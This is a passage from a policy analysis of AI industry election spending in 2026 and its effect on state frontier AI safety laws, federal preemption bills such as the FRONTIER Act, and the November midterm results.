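The same amount of money usually has more effect in a state legislative race than in a larger race because the district has fewer people and fewer groups compete for their attention. Advertising also has larger effects in races for offices that voters know little about. Forge the Future spent most of its money on digital ads, mail and phone calls, which a committee can aim at one district more easily than television ads.

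The table compares outside spending with the average 2020 census population of each kind of district. The spending figures cover different things, so they give only a rough idea of the cost of taking part.

| Race | Residents | Outside money counted | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois House, four primaries | 109,000 | $188,000 on average, from Meta's committee | $1.70 |
| Illinois 2nd, US House primary | 754,000 | $1.4 million from Leading the Future's network for Jesse Jackson Jr. | $1.90 |
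| Texas, US House primary | 767,000 | $747,000 from Leading the Future's network for Chris Gober | $1.00 |
| California Assembly District 68 | 494,000 | $3.6 million given to large committees formed for the race | $7.30 |
| California Senate District 24 | 988,000 | $7.9 million given to large committees formed for the race | $8.00 |
| California Assembly District 67 | 494,000 | $9.2 million in the primary, for Pulido and against Briceño | $18.60 |

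In Illinois, Meta's committee spent less than one-seventh as much per race as Leading the Future spent on Jackson, but about the same amount per resident. It also faced less competition from other spenders. Super PACs spent roughly $31 million on the state's US House primaries, according to In These Times' *After a Torrent of Dark Money, AIPAC and Corporate Interests Flop*. A committee linked to a pro-Israel group spent almost $4.4 million supporting Donna Miller, who beat Jackson. In another district, Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on the winner, Melissa Bean, but a committee also linked to a pro-Israel group spent $3.9 million on her.

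Each California state senator represents more people than a member of Congress does. The $9.2 million spent on one Assembly primary is more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. An individual can give a legislative candidate only $5,900 per election, so a candidate would need about 1,560 donors giving the maximum to match that amount in a primary.

Meta's $65 million could therefore cover far more races in some states than in others. It would pay for almost 350 races at Meta's average spending per race in Illinois, but only seven at the cost of the campaign against Briceño. Costs in Utah are closer to those in Illinois, since only about 10,000 people voted in Fiefia's primary. A company that wanted to stop frontier AI safety bills from spreading could afford to oppose nearly every sponsor in states like Utah, even if it had to choose its targets in California.

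## State AI safety bills after the threat

A company that can afford to oppose nearly every sponsor of an AI safety bill may never need to if legislators stop writing these bills or governors weaken them. The RAISE Act is the most direct test because the governor had not yet signed it when Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores for sponsoring it. The bills other states considered in 2026 give some idea of whether legislators elsewhere held back after that attack.

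### The RAISE Act from passage to amendment

New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025. Leading the Future launched in August and planned to begin in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio (Jenkins, 2025, *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*). It named Bores as its first target on 17 November, while Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding what to do with the act.

In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Brennen (2026) explains in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that the order created a task force to challenge laws that were not "minimally burdensome". It also directed officials to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called it the first major state AI bill to pass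 despite the order.

Hochul signed the act on the condition that lawmakers would rewrite it in 2026. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word. She treated the proposal as her best offer and legislators would not accept it, so the talks seemed to stall, but legislative leaders eventually won several additions. Lawmakers introduced the agreed text in January, the day before their new session began, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

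| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or a smaller model trained from such a model | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
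| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Disclosure | A published safety protocol, reviewed yearly | A published framework, a report with each new model, and summaries every three months of risks from internal use |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
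| Regulator | The state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules |

The amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%. The amendments also base the full duties on revenue instead of computing costs, which lets some developers avoid them. Route Fifty points out that many AI companies have raised millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and that Chinese developers generally have lower revenues too.

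AGORA's text of the version that passed in June 2025 does not require a yearly outside audit. Cooley lists the audit among the things the amendments removed, probably because it compared the final law with an earlier draft.

The law firm Morrison Foerster took a milder view of the changes, writing in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the core transparency requirements remain largely intact. That is fair on disclosure, and the final text requires some reports that the first did not. But the final text dropped the ban on release, which was the part that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

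The final law is stronger than Hochul's opening offer. She had proposed giving developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and requiring reports only when an incident had definitely occurred. Developers will have 72 hours under the final law, and must also report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. They must describe in detail how they will "handle" risks, whereas Hochul's draft used the word "approach". Bores argued that the result proved "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and his co-sponsor Andrew Gounardes called the law the strongest in the country.

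### Why Hochul rewrote the act

Most of the changes came from Hochul's use of California's SB 53 as her template, including the revenue threshold, the definition of catastrophic risk and the framework. A shared standard lets a developer prepare one set of documents for both states, and Hochul could have wanted that without any pressure.

Lobbying is harder to separate from the wish to match California, because SB 53 became law only after significant changes that AI developers had requested, Route Fifty reports. By copying it, Hochul adopted a text the industry had already helped to shape. Gounardes said technology and venture capital firms had tried "to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". He took part in the negotiations and had reason to make the final deal sound hard-won, but his account fits the history of the text.

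The federal threat may have made a milder law more attractive, because a New York law that matched California's would have been no easier to single out in court than California's. Still, Governor Hochul could have vetoed the act if she had mainly feared Trump's order. She signed it and wrote on X that "the federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI."

Of the possible explanations for Hochul's proposal, election money has the least evidence. Leading the Future was attacking Bores's campaign for Congress, and no published account connects its spending to her proposal. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows that a governor could reject a ban on release without pressure from a super PAC. The act's sponsors also kept bargaining after the network named Bores as a target, and they got more than Hochul had first offered. Hochul was preparing to run for re-election in 2026 and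 may have worried privately about the same donors, which she would have had good reason not to mention.

### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Two Democrats, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, sponsored it. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Senate Republican leader John Curran co-sponsored it, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

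SB 315 has the same thresholds as SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, and the same deadlines and fines as the RAISE Act. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect at the start of 2027, but the requirements for audits and published frameworks begin a year later. The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees and to update them monthly on what the company has done. A developer may follow a federal standard instead only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's.

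Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, said auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A company could follow its framework fully and still release a risky model.

Illinois legislators had good reason to know about the AI industry's political spending when they voted on the bill. Leading the Future had named Illinois as one of its first four states, and Meta's committee had spent heavily on state House primaries there in March. Still, no House member voted against the bill two months later.

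But the vote was a weak test of legislators' courage, because Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known AI developers, supported the bill. Anthropic sent representatives to the signing, and OpenAI praised the "reverse federalism" by which states with similar laws could lead the way to a national framework. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that "a key voice in the debate had a sudden change of heart" and backed the bill, apparently a reference to OpenAI.

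The industry was divided on the audit. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee in May that private auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards to guide them. Illinois legislators kept the audit, which advocates had failed to get into the earlier California and New York laws. On this point, Illinois went further than either state had gone before the super PACs began to spend.

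### A harder test in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter proposal in July 2026. Its sponsor, the Democratic senator Barry Finegold, had started from S. 2630, a bill that reproduced California's text. The later version would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months. The evaluators would examine the models themselves, rather than only checking whether a company had followed its own plan.

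The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology firms over this proposal's evaluations. OpenAI, which had supported the Illinois bill, warned that the Massachusetts proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI's support for state laws therefore seems to depend on how closely they resemble existing ones.

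Finegold continued to support state AI safeguards after the threat. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reports that he argued at an Axios event in October that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in. Anthropic, whose logo was on the stage, is a party to the dispute, so a legislator in his position has a wealthy ally as well as wealthy opponents.

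The Senate's vote is better evidence against deterrence than the Illinois vote, since senators acted against the wishes of OpenAI and Google a month after Bores lost. But the evaluations are one section of a large economic development bill, so a senator could support the bill for many other reasons and would be hard to attack for it.

The House version has no frontier AI provisions. It passed by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, before the Senate added such provisions to its version, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Six negotiators, including Finegold, began trying to combine the two versions on 30 July and had not agreed by early December. The bill dies unless both chambers pass a final text by 5 January 2027. The House's chief budget writer said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then under negotiation, so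 the evaluation requirement could fail for lack of time.

### The other bills

Early in the 2026 sessions, IAPP listed six states with new bills on catastrophic risk from AI models: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. By July, only Illinois's had passed both chambers.

Like SB 53, Michigan's HB 4668 is built around published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It had not become law by mid-year. In Tennessee, the advocacy group Encode AI and an ally set up Tennesseans for AI Safety and publicised a poll they had commissioned, which showed overwhelming support for the state's bill. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode used another poll in Utah for a mass texting campaign. Legislators in these states were hearing from organised supporters of regulation as well as opponents.

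Connecticut enacted California's whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers, but not its risk assessments or incident reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in early September the state's legislators were advancing further measures on audits, chatbots and privacy. But AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October comparison of the country's enacted frontier laws, covered only California, New York and Illinois.

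| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main addition to SB 53's duties | Positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE amendments | Bores and Gounardes, Democrats | Faster incident reports; a regulator that can write rules | Leading the Future endorsed the final act | Signed 27 March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Edly-Allen and Didech, Democrats | Yearly outside audit | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour; TechNet objected to the audit | Signed 6 July 2026 |
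| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Finegold, Democrat | Outside evaluation of models every four months | Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI | In negotiation in early December 2026 |
| Utah HB 286 | Fiefia, Republican | Child protection plans; reports of all thefts of model weights | The White House opposed it | No final vote in the House |

### Fewer AI laws in fewer states

The best published count of AI laws comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29, although ten of the other 21 were still in session.

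These figures cover AI laws on every subject, including chatbots, health insurance and AI-generated intimate images. The Center counts data centre laws separately and found 28 in 2026, up from 27 a year earlier. MultiState, which tracks thousands of AI bills, finds "only a handful" of frontier AI safety bills in each session, so changes in the overall count don't show what is happening to those bills.

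Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, but found no simple pattern in which states held back. States under full Republican control were almost as likely to have enacted an AI law (61%) as states under full Democratic control (69%). The states that passed none had more broadband funding at stake on average, as would be expected if the threat to that funding had worked, but the difference depended on California, which was still expected to act.

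The subjects of state AI legislation changed more than the totals did. Trump's order exempted child safety and data centre infrastructure from the state laws it asked Congress to override, and states were very active on both in 2026. They enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, up from two in 2025. Broad protection against discrimination by algorithms nearly collapsed. Fortune (2026) likewise found that lawmakers were returning with more targeted bills. Legislators may have chosen subjects that the White House would tolerate, but their voters were also angry about chatbots and data centres.

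The federal threat weakened over the year. Federal agencies missed three deadlines the order had set for 11 March, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). By September the Department of Justice had not brought the lawsuits that states had been told to expect.

### What legislators said

Legislators began talking about the super PACs almost as soon as they launched. In September 2025, Doug Fiefia of Utah and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat who co-leads the legislators' AI task force with him, argued in a joint statement to Jenkins that America would win on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses".

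Two months later, in the week that Leading the Future named Bores, Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* (2025) reported that legislators felt "even more emboldened". Congress had rejected a ban on state AI laws, and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez of New York told the outlet that states had a mandate to use the power they had protected.

The same article shows James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, becoming more cautious. After twice failing to pass a comprehensive AI bill, he planned to limit the next one to hiring and other employment decisions. He called this "a pragmatic approach" and said these were the protections "we can get now". Maroney did not mention election money, and his two defeats are enough to explain the choice. Only 9.5% of the 2025 bills that affected private companies' development or use of AI became law, according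 to the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group.

Republican lawmakers also wrote to the White House about its pressure on their bills. One told Axios (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026) that "we're going to continue to work", but that he would contact the White House once his bill was ready. He was worried about the administration, and the letter is not evidence about super PACs.

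The clearest claim that election money had frightened legislators comes from PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarizes Politico's reporting. It reports that in late 2025, federal threats and the prospect of well-funded opponents "appeared capable of freezing state action". By September 2026, that had reversed. Fiefia said that "the landscape has changed dramatically" and planned to revive his bill. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator whose earlier AI bills had stalled amid industry opposition, expected her proposal on children's chatbots to do better in 2027.

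Jeremy Kudon, who runs the industry-funded American Innovators Network, said lawmakers became more attracted to the issue as polls showed more support for regulation. His statement is useful evidence because he had no reason to exaggerate his opponents' momentum. Gallup had already found in 2025 that 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development, according to NOTUS.

No legislator is on record as having dropped or weakened a frontier AI safety bill for fear of a super PAC, and there appears to be no survey of state legislators on the question. Those who have spoken to reporters are mostly well-known sponsors who had already chosen to fight and who benefit from sounding unafraid. A legislator who gave in could say so only by admitting that they put re-election ahead of a bill they believed in.

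### Sponsorship, passage and strength

Bills that legislators never introduce leave no record, and a fall in sponsorship would be hard to detect because there are so few frontier bills. If states introduced an average of eight a year, and each arose independently, chance alone would produce six or fewer in about 31% of years. It would therefore be impossible to tell from one year's figures whether a threat had stopped two bills.

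Sponsors apparently kept coming forward. Edly-Allen, Didech and Finegold all led frontier bills through at least one chamber after Leading the Future had promised to oppose legislators like them, and bills appeared in Republican states as well. Some potential sponsors may have held back for reasons other than fear of the super PAC. MultiState says that after New York adopted California's approach, AI safety advocates seemed ready to take a year off from big political battles. Legislators in Illinois estimated that the three states with frontier laws account for about 40% of the American AI market, which leaves a fourth state with less to gain from copying them.

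Frontier AI safety bills appear to be passing more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. California and New York enacted frontier laws in 2025, while Illinois was the only new state to do so by October 2026. Where an obstacle is documented, it is usually someone other than a super PAC. The White House stopped Utah's bill, and the Massachusetts proposal is waiting on a few negotiators.

Since the attack on Bores, state bills have expanded developers' duties to let outsiders check their work. Illinois added audits, and the Massachusetts Senate went on to add outside evaluations. The strength of the bills matters more than their number because Leading the Future tolerates copies of SB 53. Many copies could look like defiance while giving the network much of what it wanted.

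SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have banned the release of dangerous models, but none of the three state laws now on the books does. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Leading the Future existed, and Hochul removed the ban from the RAISE Act afterwards, so it is difficult to blame the network for the loss. The network may still have helped make the loss permanent by campaigning to defeat Bores after he got a ban through the New York legislature.

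## The November 2026 election and the fight in Congress over state AI laws

A single federal statute could void SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 at once and stop other states from passing similar laws, which is the main reason the AI networks spent most of their money on Congress. A company fighting state AI laws one at a time has to watch about 7,400 state legislators, while Congress has 535 voting members. CNBC reported in July 2026 that AI executives and companies were betting that their election spending would let them influence the AI bills Congress was writing.

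In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and most of the Republicans the super PAC networks supported in the closest races lost. A ban on state AI laws that puts no federal rules in their place now has very little chance of passing, but a federal safety law that replaces the state laws may have a better chance than before.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop state AI regulation without putting federal rules in its place. They added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, then cut it to five years in search of a compromise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly barred states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills at the time, and if Congress had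 passed the moratorium, California and New York could have enacted them but not enforced them.

Because the moratorium was in a budget bill, it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes. The Republican-controlled Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Leading the Future launched the following month.

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried again in November 2025, this time by seeking to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the moratorium. Senator Markey's office urged Democrats to oppose the whole defence bill if it contained the moratorium, and warned that states could lose the power to protect children online or limit increases in electricity prices. The final bill did not include the moratorium.

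Trump's executive order followed in December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order left the frontier safety laws in force and relied on threatening states with lawsuits and lost funding. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded within days with a bill to bar the administration from spending federal funds on the order. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) points out that Congress still had the harder job of agreeing on its own plan to regulate AI.

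### The bills of 2026

In March 2026, five House Democrats introduced a bill to prohibit any federal preemption of state AI laws, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii filed a companion bill, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). The legislation would have kept every frontier safety law in force, but a later Congress could have repealed that protection.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which some frontier developers can share models with the federal government before release, so that officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. Because the scheme is voluntary, it does not displace the duties in state law.

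The same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious attempt to exchange federal duties for preemption of state AI laws. LawAI, a research institute, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would sign on to a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong cyber abilities, had motivated her.

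The draft would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. FPF expected this to affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois most. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI, although a chatbot law that requires changes to a model's training is hard to classify as regulating development or use.

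In return, the draft copied much of what the three states required, including published safety frameworks and incident reports. It went further by requiring large developers to hire a licensed outside organisation every six months to check their compliance and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Its reporting rule was weaker than those of New York and Illinois because it would usually have given developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. A safety group complained that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

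### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its suspension power makes it stronger in one respect than any current state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of risk.

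The bill sorts developers by their spending on AI as well as their revenue. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly outside audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to keep a licensed outside assessor with access to unredacted records at any time. The audit requirement would cover some well-funded companies that fall below the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, but not companies with no revenue.

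In exchange, a preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. The summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would end existing duties or only stop states from adding to them. Either way, a state could not respond to a later danger by passing something like the Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluations every four months. The summary mentions no expiry date for the preemption, which would have lasted three years under the June draft.

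States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could choose to receive developers' reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This role matters because the bill gives most other powers to Commerce Department officials, and an administration that dislikes AI regulation might not use those powers.

Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, also runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections might survive, since the summary does not list them among the subjects states could not regulate.

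Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office, one of the Democrats, Scott Peters of California, praised its uniform standards as better than a patchwork of fifty states' rules. Leading the Future, which supported Obernolte's re-election, makes the same argument.

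The party leaders were further apart than the sponsors. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

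| Measure | Date | Effect on frontier safety laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill | 2025 | States could not have enforced them for ten years, later five | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Moratorium in the defence bill | November 2025 | Much the same | Left out of the final bill |
| Trump's executive order | December 2025 | They stay in force, but states risk lawsuits and lost funding | No lawsuits by September 2026 |
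| Democrats' ban on preemption | March 2026 | They would stay in force | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft | June 2026 | States could not enforce rules on model development for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Federal rules would take over transparency, audits and incident reports | Sent to committee |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect the same week.

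### How the AI committees did in November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of this went to primaries, where the two networks spent $50.7 million by Sledge's count. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

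Two super PACs in the network spent $4.8 million of that $10 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the election.

Graham's race may have looked safe when the network chose it. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Even 5% of the final $79 million is about $4 million, less than the network spent on Graham alone. Either some of her support arrived in the last few days, or the forecasters Sledge relied on did not yet count South Carolina as contested. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calls her defeat one of the most shocking of the night.

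The money was unlikely to save her anyway. Sides and colleagues estimated that each vote in a Senate race costs $200. At that rate, $4.8 million would win about 24,000 votes, or less than 1.5% of the roughly 1.7 million cast in South Carolina's last midterm election.

The Republicans Public First supported also did poorly. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost in the closest races. The Democrats Public First supported did better, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, whom it supported through other groups' super PACs.

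White concludes that the crypto and AI super PACs, taken together, won all the races they were always going to win, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Crypto groups spent about twice as much as AI groups, so this conclusion applies more to them than to the AI networks, but it fits what Stan reports about Graham and the closest races.

### How safe seats raise a win rate

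By early July, both AI networks could claim win rates above 90%. CNBC counted 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. The network had also opposed Alex Bores, who lost. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races.

Public First won 91% of its races, but about $13 million of the roughly $20 million it had spent by then, or about 65%, went to the Bores race, its one defeat.

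| Group and period | Share of races won | Share of money on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, primaries to early July | 26 of 27 (96%) | About 94% |
| Public First, primaries to early July | 10 of 11 (91%) | About 35% |
| Crypto and AI super PACs together, primaries for 88 seats | 80 of 88 (91%) | 72% |

The last row comes from White, in *Election results*, which counts four of the other eight seats as losses and four as mixed. Leading the Future's dollar figure is an estimate that does not count its two undecided primaries as losses. The figure is so high because the campaign against Bores accounted for a third of the network's primary spending and counts as a win, whether or not the ads caused his defeat.

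Leading the Future's first three wins came in strongly Republican seats. Its candidates won those Republican primaries on the opening night in March, after it spent at least $500,000 on each race. Trump had endorsed at least one of the winners. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called the group's spending "OpenAI money", although OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC. Public First chose closer races that night. Three of its candidates went to runoffs, and a fourth, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, led by only about 1,000 votes after $1.6 million in support.

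A super PAC's win rate proves little about whether its ads work, because the rate also depends on which candidates the PAC supports. Suppose a super PAC supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance, and its ads have no effect. It should expect to win about 44 of the 50 races, or 88%. If it supported only the ten candidates in close races, it should expect to win half.

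A donor may still have good reasons to support likely winners, since they will vote on preemption and a new member whose first primary was expensive may remember who helped. Hunt, the network's spokesman, called its March winners future "champions for innovation in Congress". But the win rate measures how well the network predicted elections, so its influence can't be judged until those members vote.

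### A Democratic wave

The election was bad for Republicans almost everywhere. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote on 19 November that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats after winning in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. A committee that supported Republicans in close races would have seen most of them lose, whatever its views on AI.

The results for Public First's Republicans support this explanation. If voters had been punishing candidates for opposing AI safety rules, Republicans backed by the safety network should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by each network lost. But voters may not have known which network paid for which ads, since the ads rarely mentioned AI.

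This comparison can't separate the effect of the wave from the effect of anger over data centres. Trump had tied his party to data centres, posting in August that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse one. Voters who disliked data centres therefore had a reason to vote against any Republican, including those whom Public First supported.

### Data centres and public opinion

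There is strong evidence that data centres mattered, though it comes mostly from questions that asked voters about them directly. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hickok and Rotenberg work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI regulation. They also report that voters chose restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Stan, writing the day after the results came in, counted 40 of 41.

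| Survey | Date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | May 2026 | View of an AI data centre in one's own community | About 70% opposed |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Feeling about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited; 9% more excited |
| Blue Rose Research | Reported after the June primary | Importance of 39 issues | AI ranked 29th |
| NBC exit poll | November 2026 | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in the vote for Congress | 56% said crucial or major |
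| NBC exit poll | November 2026 | View of a new data centre in one's own community | 76% opposed |

The exit poll and the Blue Rose ranking measured different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Voters can call several issues a major factor without ranking them against each other. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, which can affect electricity bills and water supplies. Opinion may also have shifted between June and November, after months of advertising. Smith (2026) judges in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

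General worry about AI has grown. Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Among adults under 35, the share rose from 40% to 55% in two years.

Democrats made use of this mood. Newsweek reports that their campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on ads against data centres, while AI super PACs spent $79 million in total. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll. Climate Power, an advocacy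 group with an interest in that finding, released the poll.

Newsweek also rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters" of AI. This doesn't show that the position lost them votes, because Republicans as a group leaned towards supporting data centres, so many of those who kept their seats were probably boosters too. To show an effect, Newsweek would need to compare boosters with sceptics from the same party in similar districts.

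The wave and the networks' choice of races are enough to explain most of the results. Data centres probably made the wave larger, and in South Carolina they gave Andrews her main line of attack. But most of the anger about data centres concerned household bills, water and jobs, and voters who oppose data centres don't necessarily want audits of frontier models. In Newsweek's ratings, the two parties in Congress were close on AI safety and regulation and far apart only on data centres.

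### What the networks said, and the money they have left

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The claim is fair as a description of who will control Congress, but less so of the spending contest. It leaves out the Republicans Public First backed who lost, and the wave can explain the losses it attributes to the issue of regulation.

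White reports that the crypto and AI industries did not present the election as a defeat. Leading the Future can cite its wins in safe seats, but it had hoped for more. In March, it planned to spend $125 million on the midterms to help establish a national framework. According to White's tracker, it spent $37.3 million on races, less than a third of that amount.

Part of the reason may be that the network came to see its own ads as a liability. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had similarly said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman is not a neutral judge, given Brockman's role as a donor.

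Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million. That would pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, so the network can still threaten a legislator in 2028 even without new donations. But it no longer has the prospect of almost unlimited funding, because the Brockmans have stopped giving and other donors have now seen what their money achieved.

The network's stated goal has not changed. Vlasto told CNBC in July that Congress had to create a national framework "now and urgently". With a Democratic majority, the network will need the votes of members it did little to elect. The amount of money Public First has left is not public. In July, Carson planned to support candidates in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. Public First's position on preemption gives it more in common with the incoming committee chairs.

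### Preemption under a Democratic Congress

Democratic control removes the easiest way to pass a moratorium. The majority party decides what goes into a budget bill, so Republicans can no longer use one to override state laws with a simple majority. Scalise also will not set the House agenda. A moratorium that offered nothing in return failed in the Republican Senate in 2025, when voters were less worried about AI.

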